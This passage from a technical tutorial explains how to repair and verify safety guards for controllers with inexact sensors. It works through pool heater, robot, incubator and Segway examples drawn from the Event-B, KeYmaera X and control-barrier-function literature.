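1. "Heat" is right if the water is at 26, 27, 28 or 29 °C. Its guard permits rises of 4 to 14 degrees at 26 °C and 1 to 11 degrees at 29 °C. The rises it permits at all four temperatures are those from 4 to 11 degrees.
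2. "Keep safe" is right if the water is at 30, 31 or 32 °C. In the ordinary heater, the changes it permits at all three temperatures are those from 0 to 8 degrees.
3. The two events must lead to the same temperature, so they must make the same change. The changes they have in common are those from 4 to 8 degrees.

This is the same range that the shared-action rule gave directly. (Kobayashi and colleagues give 10 as the upper limit for "heat" in the first step. That would be correct if the temperature could be any real number, but their model uses whole degrees. The common range is the same either way.)

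The energy-saving heater changes the second step, where "keep safe" now permits only changes from 0 to 4 degrees. At 29 °C, the only change that both "heat" and "keep safe" permit is a rise of exactly 4 degrees. At 27 °C, no change satisfies both, because "heat" needs a rise of at least 6 degrees.

The first theorem of Kobayashi and colleagues gives two conditions under which this repair succeeds. For every reading, each event on the list must have a parameter value that its original guard accepts at every possible true state where that event is right. With those values, the events must also have an outcome in common. If both conditions hold, exactly one controller event is enabled at every reading, every enabled event has a possible result, and the safety invariant always holds.

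The safety proof compares the repaired controller with the original one. Whatever the true temperature is, one of the listed events is right for it. The repaired controller's outcome is allowed by every listed event, so the right event could have produced the same outcome with an exact sensor. That outcome is safe because the original controller was safe.

The comparison establishes safety, and it also shows that the repaired system can produce only sequences of true temperatures that the original system could have produced. The repaired controller therefore stays within every limit that the original controller stays within, such as the energy-saving heater's 4 degrees. This is why Kobayashi and colleagues try action-preserving repair first.

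### Action-repurposing repair

If the original guards allow no common action across all the states possible at some reading, *action-repurposing* repair may still work. It ignores those guards and finds, for each event on the list, the parameter values with which that event's action would satisfy the safety invariant from every possible true state. The controller may then use any of these events with such a value, even if a different event is right for the actual temperature.

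For the energy-saving heater at 27 °C, the repaired controller can use "heat" with a rise of 6 to 10 degrees. If the water was really at 30 °C, it would end up between 36 and 40 °C. This is safe, but the heater would have used more energy than "keep safe" allows.

The second theorem requires only that, for every reading, at least one event on the list has a parameter value that is safe from every possible true state. Its conclusions are the same as the first theorem's. The safety proof is the one given for the shared-action rule, which does not rely on the original controller being safe. This repaired controller therefore satisfies the safety invariant, but it may break the other limits in the original events.

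With Δ = 3, action-preserving repair fails only at readings of 27, 28, 42 and 43 °C, so the energy-saving heater can keep its limit at all the others. But the method of Kobayashi and colleagues applies one kind of repair to the whole model, so these four failures make it switch to action-repurposing everywhere. At 29 °C, for example, the heater may then raise the temperature by up to 8 degrees, although a rise of 4 degrees would have satisfied every requirement. A designer could instead use the action-repurposing guards only at those four readings and keep the action-preserving ones elsewhere. The result would still be safe, because the safety proof treats each reading separately.

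Action-repurposing repair can also miss a safe action, since it considers only events on the list. Suppose a pool has one event that warms cold water by d degrees, and another that replaces all the water with fresh water at 35 °C. The original model uses the replacement only above 60 °C. If the thermometer can be wrong by 6 degrees, a reading of 20 °C means that the water is between 14 and 26 °C. The coldest possible water would need to warm by at least 16 degrees and the warmest by at most 14, so no value of d works. Replacing the water would be safe at any temperature, but this event isn't on the list for a reading of 20 °C, so the repair fails. A designer who sees this failure should check whether the shared-action rule permits any other action before concluding that the sensor is too inaccurate.

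### Empty cases and the Rodin plug-in

A model with n controller events has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty lists of events, so the repaired model may need that many events. The heater's three events could give seven, and ten events could give 1,023. Many of these lists never occur. With Δ = 3, no reading leaves both "heat" and "cool" in doubt, because it would have to be at most 32 °C for "heat" and at least 38 °C for "cool". This rules out two of the heater's seven lists, leaving the five in the table.

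The error bound determines which lists can occur. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to 7 degrees, a reading of 35 °C means the true temperature is between 28 and 42 °C, and any of the three events may be right. A list with "heat" and "cool" but without "keep safe" can't occur at any error bound, because a range that includes temperatures below 30 °C and above 40 °C also includes those in between. Kobayashi and colleagues remove the events for cases that can't occur, which makes the model easier to read and reduces what the proof tools have to check.

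A plug-in for Rodin implements the whole method and produces the repaired model automatically. It uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be true. Z3 finds the empty cases and checks whether each kind of repair gives a safe controller that always has a possible action.

The guards the plug-in generates are longer than the formula for d. The guard for readings that leave "heat" and "keep safe" in doubt contains several conditions of the form "for every temperature within 3 degrees of the reading". For the heater, a few lines of algebra reduce them to 33 − r ≤ d ≤ 37 − r, which any small processor can evaluate. For complicated plants, this simplification can be the hardest step. Mitsch and Platzer, whose monitors contain similar conditions about unknown true values, use software to remove them before the system runs, leaving only ordinary arithmetic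 during operation. They found that the time this takes depends heavily on the external solvers they use.

If both kinds of repair fail, Kobayashi and colleagues leave the next step to the developers, who can install a more accurate sensor or relax the safety invariant.

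## Finding the largest error the controller can tolerate

A designer who has not yet chosen a thermometer can leave Δ as an unknown and work out how large it can get before some reading has no shared action. Kobayashi and colleagues pose this as a purchasing question. Cheaper sensors have larger errors, so the designer wants to know how large an error the heater can tolerate and still be safe.

### The pool heater's limit

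For the ordinary heater, the window of permitted changes is 10 − 2Δ degrees wide at every reading. Every reading therefore has a shared action if Δ is at most 5, and no reading does if Δ is larger.

At Δ = 5, the only safe change is d = 35 − r. The water ends up at 35 + (T − r), which can be anywhere from 30 to 40 °C depending on the sensing error. The designer can no longer choose between policies, since a heater that aimed for 34 °C could leave the water at 29 °C.

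The possible true temperatures span 2Δ degrees. When Δ exceeds 5, this range is wider than the ten-degree safe band, so no single temperature change is safe for every possible temperature. Only above the same threshold can a reading leave all three events in doubt, because the range must extend beyond both ends of the band. The heater is unsafe even when the right event is certain. With Δ = 6, a reading of 20 °C means that the water is between 14 and 26 °C. "Heat" is certainly the right event, but no single rise is safe at both 14 and 26 °C.

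The limit also depends on how an action changes the error. In the chemical tank whose reaction multiplies every distance from 35 °C by 1.5, a 2Δ-degree range of possible temperatures grows to 3Δ degrees. The wider range fits into the safe band only if Δ is at most about 3.3.

### The energy-saving heater

In their case study, Kobayashi and colleagues used the heater whose "keep safe" event may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees. They applied both kinds of repair with Δ left as a symbol, then worked out by hand which values of Δ let the resulting guards permit some change. Action-preserving repair, which keeps the 4-degree limit, works only for Δ ≤ 2. Action-repurposing repair, which may use the heating action even when "keep safe" is the right event, works up to Δ = 5.

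The limit of 2 on Δ comes from readings of 30 − Δ. At that reading, the water could be as warm as 30 °C, in which case "keep safe" may be the right event and the rise must not exceed 4 degrees. The water could also be as cold as 30 − 2Δ, which requires a rise of at least 2Δ to reach 30 °C. Both conditions can hold only if 2Δ ≤ 4. Cooling gives the same limit at readings of 40 + Δ.

With Δ = 3, a reading of 29 °C still has its one shared action. At a reading of 28 °C, the coldest possible water needs to warm by at least 5 degrees, so the repair fails, as it does at 27 °C. The number of readings at which the repair fails grows with the error bound.

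| Error bound Δ | Readings where action-preserving repair fails (°C) | Rises the repurposed heater may make at a reading of 30 − Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 4 to 10 degrees |
| 3 | 27–28 and 42–43 | 6 to 10 degrees |
| 4 | 26–29 and 41–44 | 8 to 10 degrees |
| 5 | 25–30 and 40–45 | 10 degrees |

Repurposing gives up the energy saving. With Δ = 5 and a reading of 25 °C, the water may already be at 30 °C and need no heating, but the repurposed heater has to warm it by 10 degrees, to 40 °C. The original heater would have stopped at 34 °C or below.

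### Actuator errors, uneven errors and fixed steps

Heaters are inexact too. If the real change can differ from d by up to η degrees, the coldest possible result is r − Δ + d − η and the hottest is r + Δ + d + η. Some d keeps both inside the safe band only if

2Δ + 2η ≤ 10.

With a thermometer accurate to 3 degrees, the heater's own error can therefore be at most 2 degrees.

The two errors add up because they have the same effect on the water. If a heater is set to 35 °C and its reading is 2 degrees too low, it heats the water 2 degrees too much, just as it would if the reading were perfect and the heater overshot by 2 degrees. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) applies this idea to machines that move continuously. It converts measurement error into actuation error to prove that a controller with a suitable safety margin stays safe as long as the measurement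 error is small.

An actuator's error often grows with the size of the action, and the largest sensor error the controller can tolerate then depends on the reading. Suppose that Δ = 3 and the heater is accurate to within 10% of the change it makes. At a reading of 10 °C, no change is safe, because the water may be at 7 °C, where the controller must order an increase of at least 25.6 degrees, or at 13 °C, where it can order at most 24.5. A safe change exists only at readings from 15 to 55 °C.

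The error may be larger in one direction than in the other. If the true temperature lies between r − a and r + b, the permitted changes run from 30 + a − r to 40 − b − r. Some change is therefore permitted whenever a + b ≤ 10, a condition that depends only on the total width of the error range. For the thermometer that may read up to 3 °C too low but at most 1 °C too high, a = 1 and b = 3, which leaves a window of 6 degrees. Treating it as a thermometer with Δ = 3 would leave only 4. A constant error does not narrow the window, because the designer can subtract it from the reading.

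Some heaters can change the temperature only in multiples of a fixed step q. A window of length q or more always contains such a multiple, so 10 − 2Δ ≥ q is enough. With Δ = 3, steps of up to 4 degrees are safe at any reading. If the thermometer shows only whole degrees, steps of 5 degrees also work, because the window then contains five consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 5.

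All these allowances come out of the same ten degrees:

a + b + 2η + q ≤ 10.

A thermometer accurate to 3 degrees, a heater accurate to 1 degree and steps of 2 degrees use up exactly ten degrees. The designer can then compare the price of this combination with the prices of others that fit. For example, a heater accurate to half a degree would allow steps of 3 degrees with the same thermometer.

### Deviations that have no size

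Many systems rely on assumptions that a single number can't describe, such as the order in which an operator presses keys. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define the robustness of a program as the largest set of unexpected environment behaviours under which it still meets a given requirement. Their method has four steps.

1. Combine a model of the machine with an error state that it enters when it violates the requirement, and hide every step in which the environment takes no part.
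2. Mark as lost every state from which hidden steps alone can lead to the error state.
3. Group together the states that the environment cannot tell apart, and mark a group as lost if any state in it is lost.
4. Delete everything marked as lost.

The *weakest assumption* describes every environment in which the machine meets the requirement. Removing the normal behaviour from this description leaves the deviations the machine can tolerate.

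They tried this on a model of a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, whose overdoses killed several patients. An operator might select X-rays by mistake, go back, select the much weaker electron beam and fire it. If the machine was still switching modes, it could fire X-rays without the part that spreads them out. In a redesign, the machine ignores the firing key until it has finished switching modes. The analysis showed that the redesign tolerates everything the original did, plus this sequence and two other types of operator error.

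The method can also reveal unintended tolerance. The alternating bit protocol resends messages to cope with an unreliable network, and the analysis found 107 classes of deviation that it tolerates. Message loss, duplication and corruption accounted for 99 of them. Zhang, Garlan and Kang noticed from the other eight that the protocol also tolerates acknowledgements that the receiver never sent.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes deviations as extra transitions in the model of the environment. A system may then have several largest sets of deviations that it tolerates, because two deviations can be harmless separately but dangerous together. The heater likewise tolerates a sensing error of 5 degrees or an actuator error of 5 degrees, but not both. The time needed to find all the largest sets can grow exponentially with the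 size of the models.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the weakest assumption to a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The analysis leaves out the network and computes which estimates would be safe. In the simplest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right, so there are nine possible estimates. If it is on the right and pointing right, it must turn left at once, and only three of the nine estimates make the controller do so. One of these three gives the wrong position and another gives the wrong heading. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, six estimates are safe, because only a right turn would take it off the taxiway. Engineers can test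 the network against these lists, which is a weaker requirement than a correct estimate every time.

### Limits for one particular controller

The heater's limit of 5 degrees applies to the best possible controller, and a particular controller may tolerate less. For example, a heater controller with a fixed target of 33 °C is safe only up to Δ = 3.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured such a limit for another taxiing aircraft, which had to stay within 10 m of the centre line. They recorded a network's errors on simulated runway images and calculated bounds that covered a growing share of these errors. For each set of bounds, they computed the states from which the worst possible errors could force the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The aircraft's starting state remained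 safe when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the recorded errors. At 99.7% the controller was no longer safe, but changing how strongly it responded to the estimated position and heading made it safe again. Retuning a controller is therefore worth trying before replacing its sensor.

The exact limit usually cannot be found for a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore search for the smallest deviation that makes the controller fail. One search proposes changes to the system, such as a stronger response to steering commands, and another looks for a failure under each change. In one of their six test systems, a simulated moon landing, this two-level search found many failures, some after very small changes, while an existing tool adapted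 to do everything in one search found none. The smallest deviation found to cause a failure is only an upper limit on what the controller tolerates, since an even smaller one may also cause a failure. For the pool heater, such a search might find a failure at Δ = 5.1, but it could not prove that the heater is safe at 5.

### What to do when no action is safe

If the error is above the limit, doing nothing does not solve the problem. Leaving the water alone is the change d = 0, and the guard would permit that change if it were safe from every possible true state.

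A *better sensor* keeps all the original behaviour, and it may need to be more accurate only at some readings. With Δ = 3, the energy-saving heater needs a thermometer accurate to 2 degrees only at the four readings where action-preserving repair fails.

*Repurposing* needs no new equipment, but someone has to decide whether the lost behaviour matters. Letting the heater exceed the energy-saving limit only costs money. If a limit on "keep safe" protected swimmers from sudden temperature changes, it would belong in the safety invariant, and repurposing would have to respect it.

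*Relaxing a requirement* helps only if that requirement sets the limit. Widening the safe band to 28–42 °C would raise the repurposed heater's tolerance from 5 to 7 degrees. It would not help action-preserving repair, which would still need 2Δ ≤ 4. Allowing "keep safe" a change of 6 degrees would raise the tolerance of action-preserving repair to 3 degrees and make the existing thermometer good enough.

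Studies of software have found that weakening a requirement sometimes lets a system tolerate more deviations and sometimes makes no difference. Zhang, Garlan and Kang found that a radiation machine tolerated more operator errors when the requirement forbade only overdoses than when it also forbade underdoses. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled a voting machine that a corrupt official could use after a voter had left without confirming a choice. One requirement forbade the official to select, vote for or confirm a candidate, and a weaker one forbade only confirming. The machine tolerated the same deviations under both.

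The controller can also get more information before it acts. Lin and colleagues simulated a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images, with an error that grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction while it drives in the dark. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they computed how long the rover could safely drive without lights, and the rover switched them on only when that time ran out. Similarly, a pool heater could take a measurement with a more accurate thermometer at the few readings where it needs one. Past readings can sometimes narrow the possible true states without new equipment.

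The last choice is to *hand over control* to a person or a fallback controller. This helps only if the new controller has better information or can take an action the original can't. A fallback heater with the same thermometer and the same available changes would be no better off, but an attendant could close the pool.

For a moving machine, the fallback controller's whole manoeuvre must be safe from every possible true state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which a safe controller exists despite limited inputs and an uncertain state estimate. To do this, it bounds how far the true motion can depart from the motion predicted from the estimate. For one class of systems, the bound is the initial error multiplied by e^(Lτ), where τ is the time since the manoeuvre began and L limits how strongly the machine's motion depends on its state. If L is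 1 per second, an initial error of 0.5 m can grow to about 3.7 m in two seconds. The bound is therefore most useful for short manoeuvres, and an error that is tolerable for a quick stop may be too large for a long one.

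## Guards for a plant that keeps changing between readings

The pool heater can correct any temperature in a single step, and Kobayashi and colleagues require the water to be safe only immediately after that step. The heater's guard therefore needs to check only one step ahead.

A real heating element stays hot after the controller switches it off and keeps warming the water, and the temperature keeps changing while the controller waits for its next reading. A one-step guard can therefore permit an action that leaves the water inside the safe band but gives the controller no way to keep it there.

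### Why one step is not enough for a slow heater

Suppose the water source is steady, but the heater stores so much heat that its effect can change only gradually. If the water rose by v degrees in the last step, it must rise by v − 1, v or v + 1 degrees in the next. The water is now at 37 °C and rose by 2 degrees in the last step. A one-step guard permits a rise of 3 degrees, because 40 °C is still safe. But the water must then rise by at least 2 more degrees in the following step, which takes it to at least 42 °C.

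After a rise of v degrees, even the fastest slowdown adds another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 degrees, which is v(v − 1)/2. Warming water can therefore stay at or below 40 °C only if

T + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 40.

Together with the safe band, this condition forms the inductive invariant that the guard must preserve while the water is warming, and it is smaller than the safe band. The water may be at most 40 °C after a rise of 1 degree, 39 °C after 2 degrees, 37 °C after 3 and 34 °C after 4. The guard may therefore permit a rise of w degrees only if T + w(w + 1)/2 ≤ 40. At 37 °C, this allows a rise of 2 degrees but not 3.

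If the thermometer can be wrong by Δ, the guard has to use r + Δ in place of T. But reducing the rise by 1 degree requires no reading. It always preserves the invariant, because the invariant already leaves room for the fastest slowdown. The designer can therefore permit this action at every reading, so a larger error makes the controller slow down earlier but never leaves it without a permitted action.

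### Proving safety between two decisions

For a plant that changes continuously, the proof has to cover every moment between two decisions. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for this purpose. It describes a machine and its controller as a program in which some of the statements are differential equations. A safety claim in this language has the form

assumptions → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

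Here "ctrl" chooses an action that passes its guard, and "plant" lets the physical system change for a while according to its differential equations. The star repeats the pair any number of times, and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds at the end of every run. Since a run may end at any point during a plant phase, the claim also covers the time between decisions. The proof needs an inductive invariant, as in Event-B, but the differential equations must preserve it too.

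Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this logic and the theorem prover KeYmaera to derive a guard for a robot among moving obstacles. The robot moves at speed v, accelerates by at most A and brakes at rate b. Obstacles move at up to V, and the controller decides at least once every τ seconds. If the robot's measured position can be wrong by Δ, it may choose a new path and accelerate only when its measured distance from the obstacle is more than

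v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aτ²/2 + τ(v + V)) + Δ.

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The third allows for a full cycle of acceleration before the next decision and the longer braking that follows. The sensing error adds directly to their sum. For a robot moving at 2 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s², V = 1 m/s and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the required distance is about 2.46 m with an exact sensor and 2.56 m with an error of up to 10 cm.

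When the test fails, the robot brakes. Braking is always permitted, so this controller cannot get stuck either. This is partly because Mitsch and colleagues define safety as *passive safety*, which counts only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. An obstacle can still run into a stopped robot, but that collision does not count.

An algorithm can find such guards automatically. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents one that takes a model with blanks for the guards and fills them with conditions that are provably safe and as permissive as possible, adding assumptions if needed.

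### An incubator with no safe fallback

*Safe Temperature Regulation* (Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, 2026) studies an insulated box with a heater and a fan, whose air must stay between 36.5 and 37.75 °C at all times. This plant has no equivalent of braking. The controller can only switch the heater on or off, and each choice lasts one control cycle.

Their model treats the heater and the air as two separate bodies, each with a single temperature. Write H for the temperature of the heater, T for that of the air and S for that of the room. Then

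C_h · dH/dt = P − G_h(H − T)

C_c · dT/dt = G_h(H − T) − G_c(T − S).

P is the heater's electrical power, about 18.9 watts when the heater is on and zero when it is off. C_h and C_c are the heat capacities of the heater and the air. G_h describes how easily heat flows from the heater to the air, and G_c how easily it flows from the air to the room. The controller affects the air only through the heater, which takes time to warm up and cool down.

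Neither switch position is always safe. If the air is at 37.7 °C and the heater at 60 °C, the heater will warm the air past the upper limit even if the controller switches it off. If the air is at 36.55 °C and the heater at only 40 °C, the air will drop below the lower limit before the heater is hot enough, even if the controller switches it on. The air is inside the safe band in both cases, but no sequence of actions can keep it there. The guards have to keep the system out of such states.

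### Deriving the heating and cooling bounds

If the heater stayed at temperature H, the air would eventually settle at a weighted average of the heater and room temperatures:

E(H) = (G_h H + G_c S)/(G_h + G_c).

The air warms when it is below E(H) and cools when it is above. As long as E(H) is between 36.5 and 37.75 °C, the air cannot leave that band, because it cannot warm further at the upper limit or cool further at the lower one. The inductive invariant is therefore that both T and E(H) lie in the band.

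Isasa and colleagues split the condition on E(H) into two parts, which they call a *directional invariant*. When the air is warming, E(H) must not be above the upper limit, and when it is cooling, E(H) must not be below the lower limit. While the air temperature is inside the band, this is equivalent to keeping E(H) within both limits, since warming air is below E(H) and cooling air is above it. The split makes the proof easier because only one limit matters at a time.

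The guards must keep E(H) in the band for a whole cycle after each decision. The numbers below use the first of the paper's four parameter sets, with a room at 20 °C and a 3-second cycle. These two values reproduce the published bounds to within 0.02 °C.

1. E(H) is at most 37.75 °C when the heater is at or below 50.66 °C.
2. A heater that is on warms by at most P/C_h, or 0.40 °C per second, because any heat it gives to the air only slows it down. In one cycle it gains at most 1.20 °C.
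3. The controller may therefore switch the heater on, or leave it on, only if H is at most 49.46 °C.
4. E(H) is at least 36.5 °C when the heater is at or above 48.50 °C.
5. A heater that is off cools at the rate G_h(H − T)/C_h. Isasa and colleagues replace H − T by H, which can only exaggerate the cooling because the model assumes that the air is never below 0 °C. In one cycle the heater then loses at most 1.4% of its temperature, or about 0.69 °C.
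6. The controller may therefore switch the heater off, or leave it off, only if H is at least 49.19 °C.

In general, with T_min and T_max for the limits of the band, the heater may be on if H ≤ B_heat and off if H ≥ B_cool, where

B_heat = (T_max(G_h + G_c) − G_c S)/G_h − Pτ/C_h

B_cool = (T_min(G_h + G_c) − G_c S)/G_h × C_h/(C_h − G_h τ).

Neither guard tests the air temperature, although the controller has to regulate it. If the air starts in the band, keeping the heater within its limits is enough to keep the air there.

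The controller always has a permitted action if B_heat is at least as large as B_cool. Both bounds depend only on fixed properties of the system, so the designer can check this once, before building anything. For the incubator, the two guards overlap by only about 0.3 °C. If the cycle were longer than about 3.4 seconds, they would no longer overlap, and the controller would have no permitted action at some heater temperatures.

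The argument also assumes that the heater gets warmer whenever it is on. Otherwise, E(H) could fall below the lower limit during heating. The most heat the air can draw from the heater within these limits is G_h(50.66 − 36.5), or about 3.1 watts, so an 18.9-watt heater easily satisfies the assumption.

### The KeYmaera X proof

Isasa and colleagues proved the controller safe in KeYmaera X. The proof covers unlimited running time and every set of parameters that satisfies its assumptions, so another designer can use the guards for a different heater that meets those assumptions without redoing the proof. Earlier verifications of this kind of heat model computed the states a system could reach, a method that works only for specific parameter values.

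The proof that the invariant holds divides the system's behaviour into four cases, by whether the heater is on or off and whether the air is warming or cooling. In each case the temperatures move in only one direction, so simple bounds on them are enough. The model lets the air switch between warming and cooling any number of times within a cycle. The proof also uses a local invariant for each switch position, which only has to hold for one cycle. The one for heating, for example, is that the heater's temperature stays between its value at the start of the cycle and that value plus the maximum gain.

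KeYmaera X can check automatically whether a set of differential equations preserves a proposed invariant. The assumptions for each check still had to be chosen by hand, because the calculation ran out of time when there were too many. Failed attempts exposed unnoticed assumptions, such as the minimum heater power, and the software's search for counterexamples showed what could go wrong without them.

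To rely on the result, one has to trust only the model and the small part of KeYmaera X that checks proofs. The model assumes that the air starts inside the band and the heater starts between the two bounds, so the proof does not cover warming up a cold box.

### Four experiments

Isasa and colleagues then ran the controller on a real incubator. To test the limits of the guards, they chose a version that leaves the heater on for as long as the heating guard allows, then off for as long as the cooling guard allows.

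They fitted the model's parameters to a recorded run. Several combinations fitted well, so they tested two. They also changed one parameter in each to see how much an error in the model would matter.

| Parameter set | Origin | B_heat (°C) | B_cool (°C) | Measured air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted to data | 49.47 | 49.17 | Stayed in the band |
| 2 | Fitted to data | 57.56 | 56.75 | Stayed in the band |
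| 3 | Set 2 with C_c almost doubled | 58.02 | 57.22 | Stayed in the band |
| 4 | Set 1 with G_c increased by half | 55.92 | 55.24 | Left the band |

The third result agrees with the theory, since neither bound depends on C_c, the heat capacity of the air. (The bounds for sets 2 and 3 still differ slightly, which a room about 0.4 °C cooler would explain.) Not depending on C_c matters in practice because putting objects in the box changes its heat capacity, and the designer may not know what people will put there. Both bounds do depend on G_c, and a 50% error in it made the controller unsafe.

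The evidence is limited to one run of about ten minutes for each set. The recorded temperature was the average of two air sensors, so the experiments show only that this average stayed in the band. With a band only 1.25 °C wide, a sensor error of a few tenths of a degree could hide a violation.

Both guards depend on the heater's temperature, but the incubator has no sensor on its heater. The controller estimates this temperature with a *Kalman filter*, a method that combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. *Model-Based Monitoring and State Estimation for Digital Twins* (Feng, Gomes and Larsen, 2023) describes this filter for the same incubator. In each cycle, the filter predicts the heater and air temperatures from the model, compares the predicted air temperature with the measured one, and uses the difference to correct both predictions.

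With a perfect model and no noise, two successive air temperature readings would be enough to calculate the heater's temperature, because the air warms faster when the heater is hotter. But with parameter set 1, an error of 0.1 °C in the measured change over 3 seconds would shift the result by about 3.7 °C, so the filter has to combine many readings for a more accurate estimate.

The table also shows that the estimates cannot all have been accurate. The controller switched the heater off near 49 °C in one successful run and near 57 °C in the other, with the same box and nearly the same air temperature. At least one of the two models must have been wrong about the heater by roughly 4 °C. Both runs were probably safe because the guards and the filter used the same model. A model that overestimates the heater's temperature also sets the bounds too high, and the two errors largely cancel if it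 predicts the air temperature correctly. The errors did not cancel in the fourth run, and Isasa and colleagues attribute that failure to the filter, whose estimate no longer fitted the real system.

### Adding the sensing error to the on/off guards

Isasa and colleagues treat the estimated heater temperature as exact in their guards. Their paper does not add an error bound, but the shared-action rule makes this easy. Let r be the estimate, and suppose the true heater temperature is always between r − δ and r + δ. Heating must be safe for the hottest possible heater, and switching off must be safe for the coolest, so the guards become

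on only if r + δ ≤ B_heat, and off only if r − δ ≥ B_cool.

At least one action is available at every estimate if B_cool + δ ≤ B_heat − δ, or

2δ ≤ B_heat − B_cool.

The controller can therefore tolerate an error of about 0.15 °C with parameter set 1 and about 0.4 °C with set 2. If the error could reach 0.2 °C with set 1, neither guard would hold at an estimate of 49.3 °C, because heating would require an estimate of at most 49.27 °C and switching off would require one of at least 49.37 °C.

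These limits are small because the control cycle uses up most of the available range. With set 1, the heater may be anywhere from 48.50 to 50.66 °C, a range of 2.16 °C. The allowance for one cycle of heating takes 1.20 °C of this, and the allowance for one cycle of cooling takes 0.69 °C. The remaining 0.27 °C has to cover twice the sensing error.

If the controller acted every second instead of every 3 seconds, it could tolerate a much larger error, about 0.77 °C. A thermometer on the heater that responded immediately and was accurate to within 0.5 °C would then be good enough, though it would be far too inaccurate for the 3-second cycle.

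A more accurate calculation of the heater's cooling also raises the tolerable error to about 0.4 °C, without new equipment. Step 5 of the derivation assumed that the heater cools as if the air were at 0 °C, but the air is never below 36.5 °C while the invariant holds. With air at 36.5 °C, the heater loses less than 0.2 °C in a cycle, and B_cool falls to about 48.67 °C.

The Kalman filter gives a most likely temperature and a spread. It does not supply a suitable δ because Feng and colleagues assume normally distributed errors, which have no maximum. Calculating δ also assumes that the model's parameters are correct. A designer who is unsure of them has to compute both bounds for every plausible combination and use the lowest B_heat and the highest B_cool. For sets 1 and 2 together, this would leave no permitted action between 49.47 and 56.75 °C. A sensor on the heater would therefore help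 calibrate the model as well as control the plant.

### Control barrier functions

Many controllers can choose an input of any strength, such as a motor's torque. Their guards often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The guard permits an input only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of αh.) The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to do so more and more slowly, and at the edge itself h may not fall at all. The condition therefore makes the safe set an inductive invariant. A *safety filter* applies it by taking the input that an ordinary controller proposes and replacing it, if necessary, with the nearest one that passes.

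Suppose a pool heater warms the water by u degrees per minute, and the water also loses 2% of its difference from the 20 °C air every minute. For the upper limit of 40 °C, let h = 40 − T and α = 0.1 per minute. The guard is then

u ≤ 0.02(T − 20) + 0.1(40 − T).

At 35 °C, the water loses 0.3 degrees per minute and is allowed to warm by at most 0.5 degrees per minute overall, so u can be at most 0.8. At 40 °C, u can be at most 0.4, which only replaces the heat the water is losing.

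### Where the extra margin comes from

The measurement-robust condition of Dean and colleagues evaluates the same guard at the estimated state and requires it to hold with some room to spare. For an error bound Δ, the margin is

Δ × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ × the size of the input).

The three numbers, called *Lipschitz constants*, limit how quickly each part of the guard can change with the state. L₁ applies to the effect of the plant's natural motion on h, L₂ to the term αh, and L₃ to the effect of the input. If the true state is within Δ of the estimate, the values of dh/dt + αh at the true and estimated states can differ by no more than the margin. So if dh/dt + αh is at least as large as the margin at the estimated state, it cannot be negative at the true state.

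In the pool example, L₁ is 0.02 and L₂ is 0.1. L₃ is zero because the heater has the same effect at any water temperature. With Δ = 3, the margin is 3 × 0.12 = 0.36, and at a reading of 35 °C the limit on u falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

The shared-action rule would permit a larger u, up to 0.56. The water may be anywhere from 32 to 38 °C, and 0.56 is the most the original guard allows at 38 °C, where it is strictest. The margin is larger than necessary because it adds the two errors as if they always made things worse together, but hotter water loses heat faster even though it is closer to the limit. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) avoids this excess margin by requiring the condition to hold at every state consistent with the estimate, which is the shared-action rule for continuous inputs.

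Dean and colleagues also calculate the largest error for which some input passes their test. An input can pass if its effect on h outweighs the uncertainty about that effect, or if the plant is already safe enough with no input. This requires Δ to be less than the larger of two ratios: the strength of the input's effect divided by L₃, and the value of dh/dt + αh with no input, divided by L₁ + L₂. Using the first ratio assumes that the input can be arbitrarily strong, which is impossible for a real motor or heater.

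*Safety Under State Uncertainty* analyzes a different margin. With this margin, when the error is too large for the original safe set to remain an inductive invariant, the proof guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged set, so it may cross the original limit. A larger margin gives a stronger guarantee, but a very large one makes the input jump in response to tiny changes in the state.

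### The Segway experiment

In simulation, Dean and colleagues added a constant error of 0.2 to a Segway's measured tilt. The Segway left the safe set with a standard safety filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter. They got the same result when they estimated tilt and position from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. In this second test, the largest estimation error with the robust filter was 0.201, slightly above the bound of 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the safety proof did not strictly apply even though the Segway stayed safe.

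Cosner, Singletary and colleagues ran the first test on a real machine in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). Their Segway had to stay behind a line 2 m from its starting point while its controller tried to drive forward at 1 m/s. Like the incubator, a Segway cannot respond at once. To slow down, it must first lean back, and its wheels have to roll forward to make it lean.

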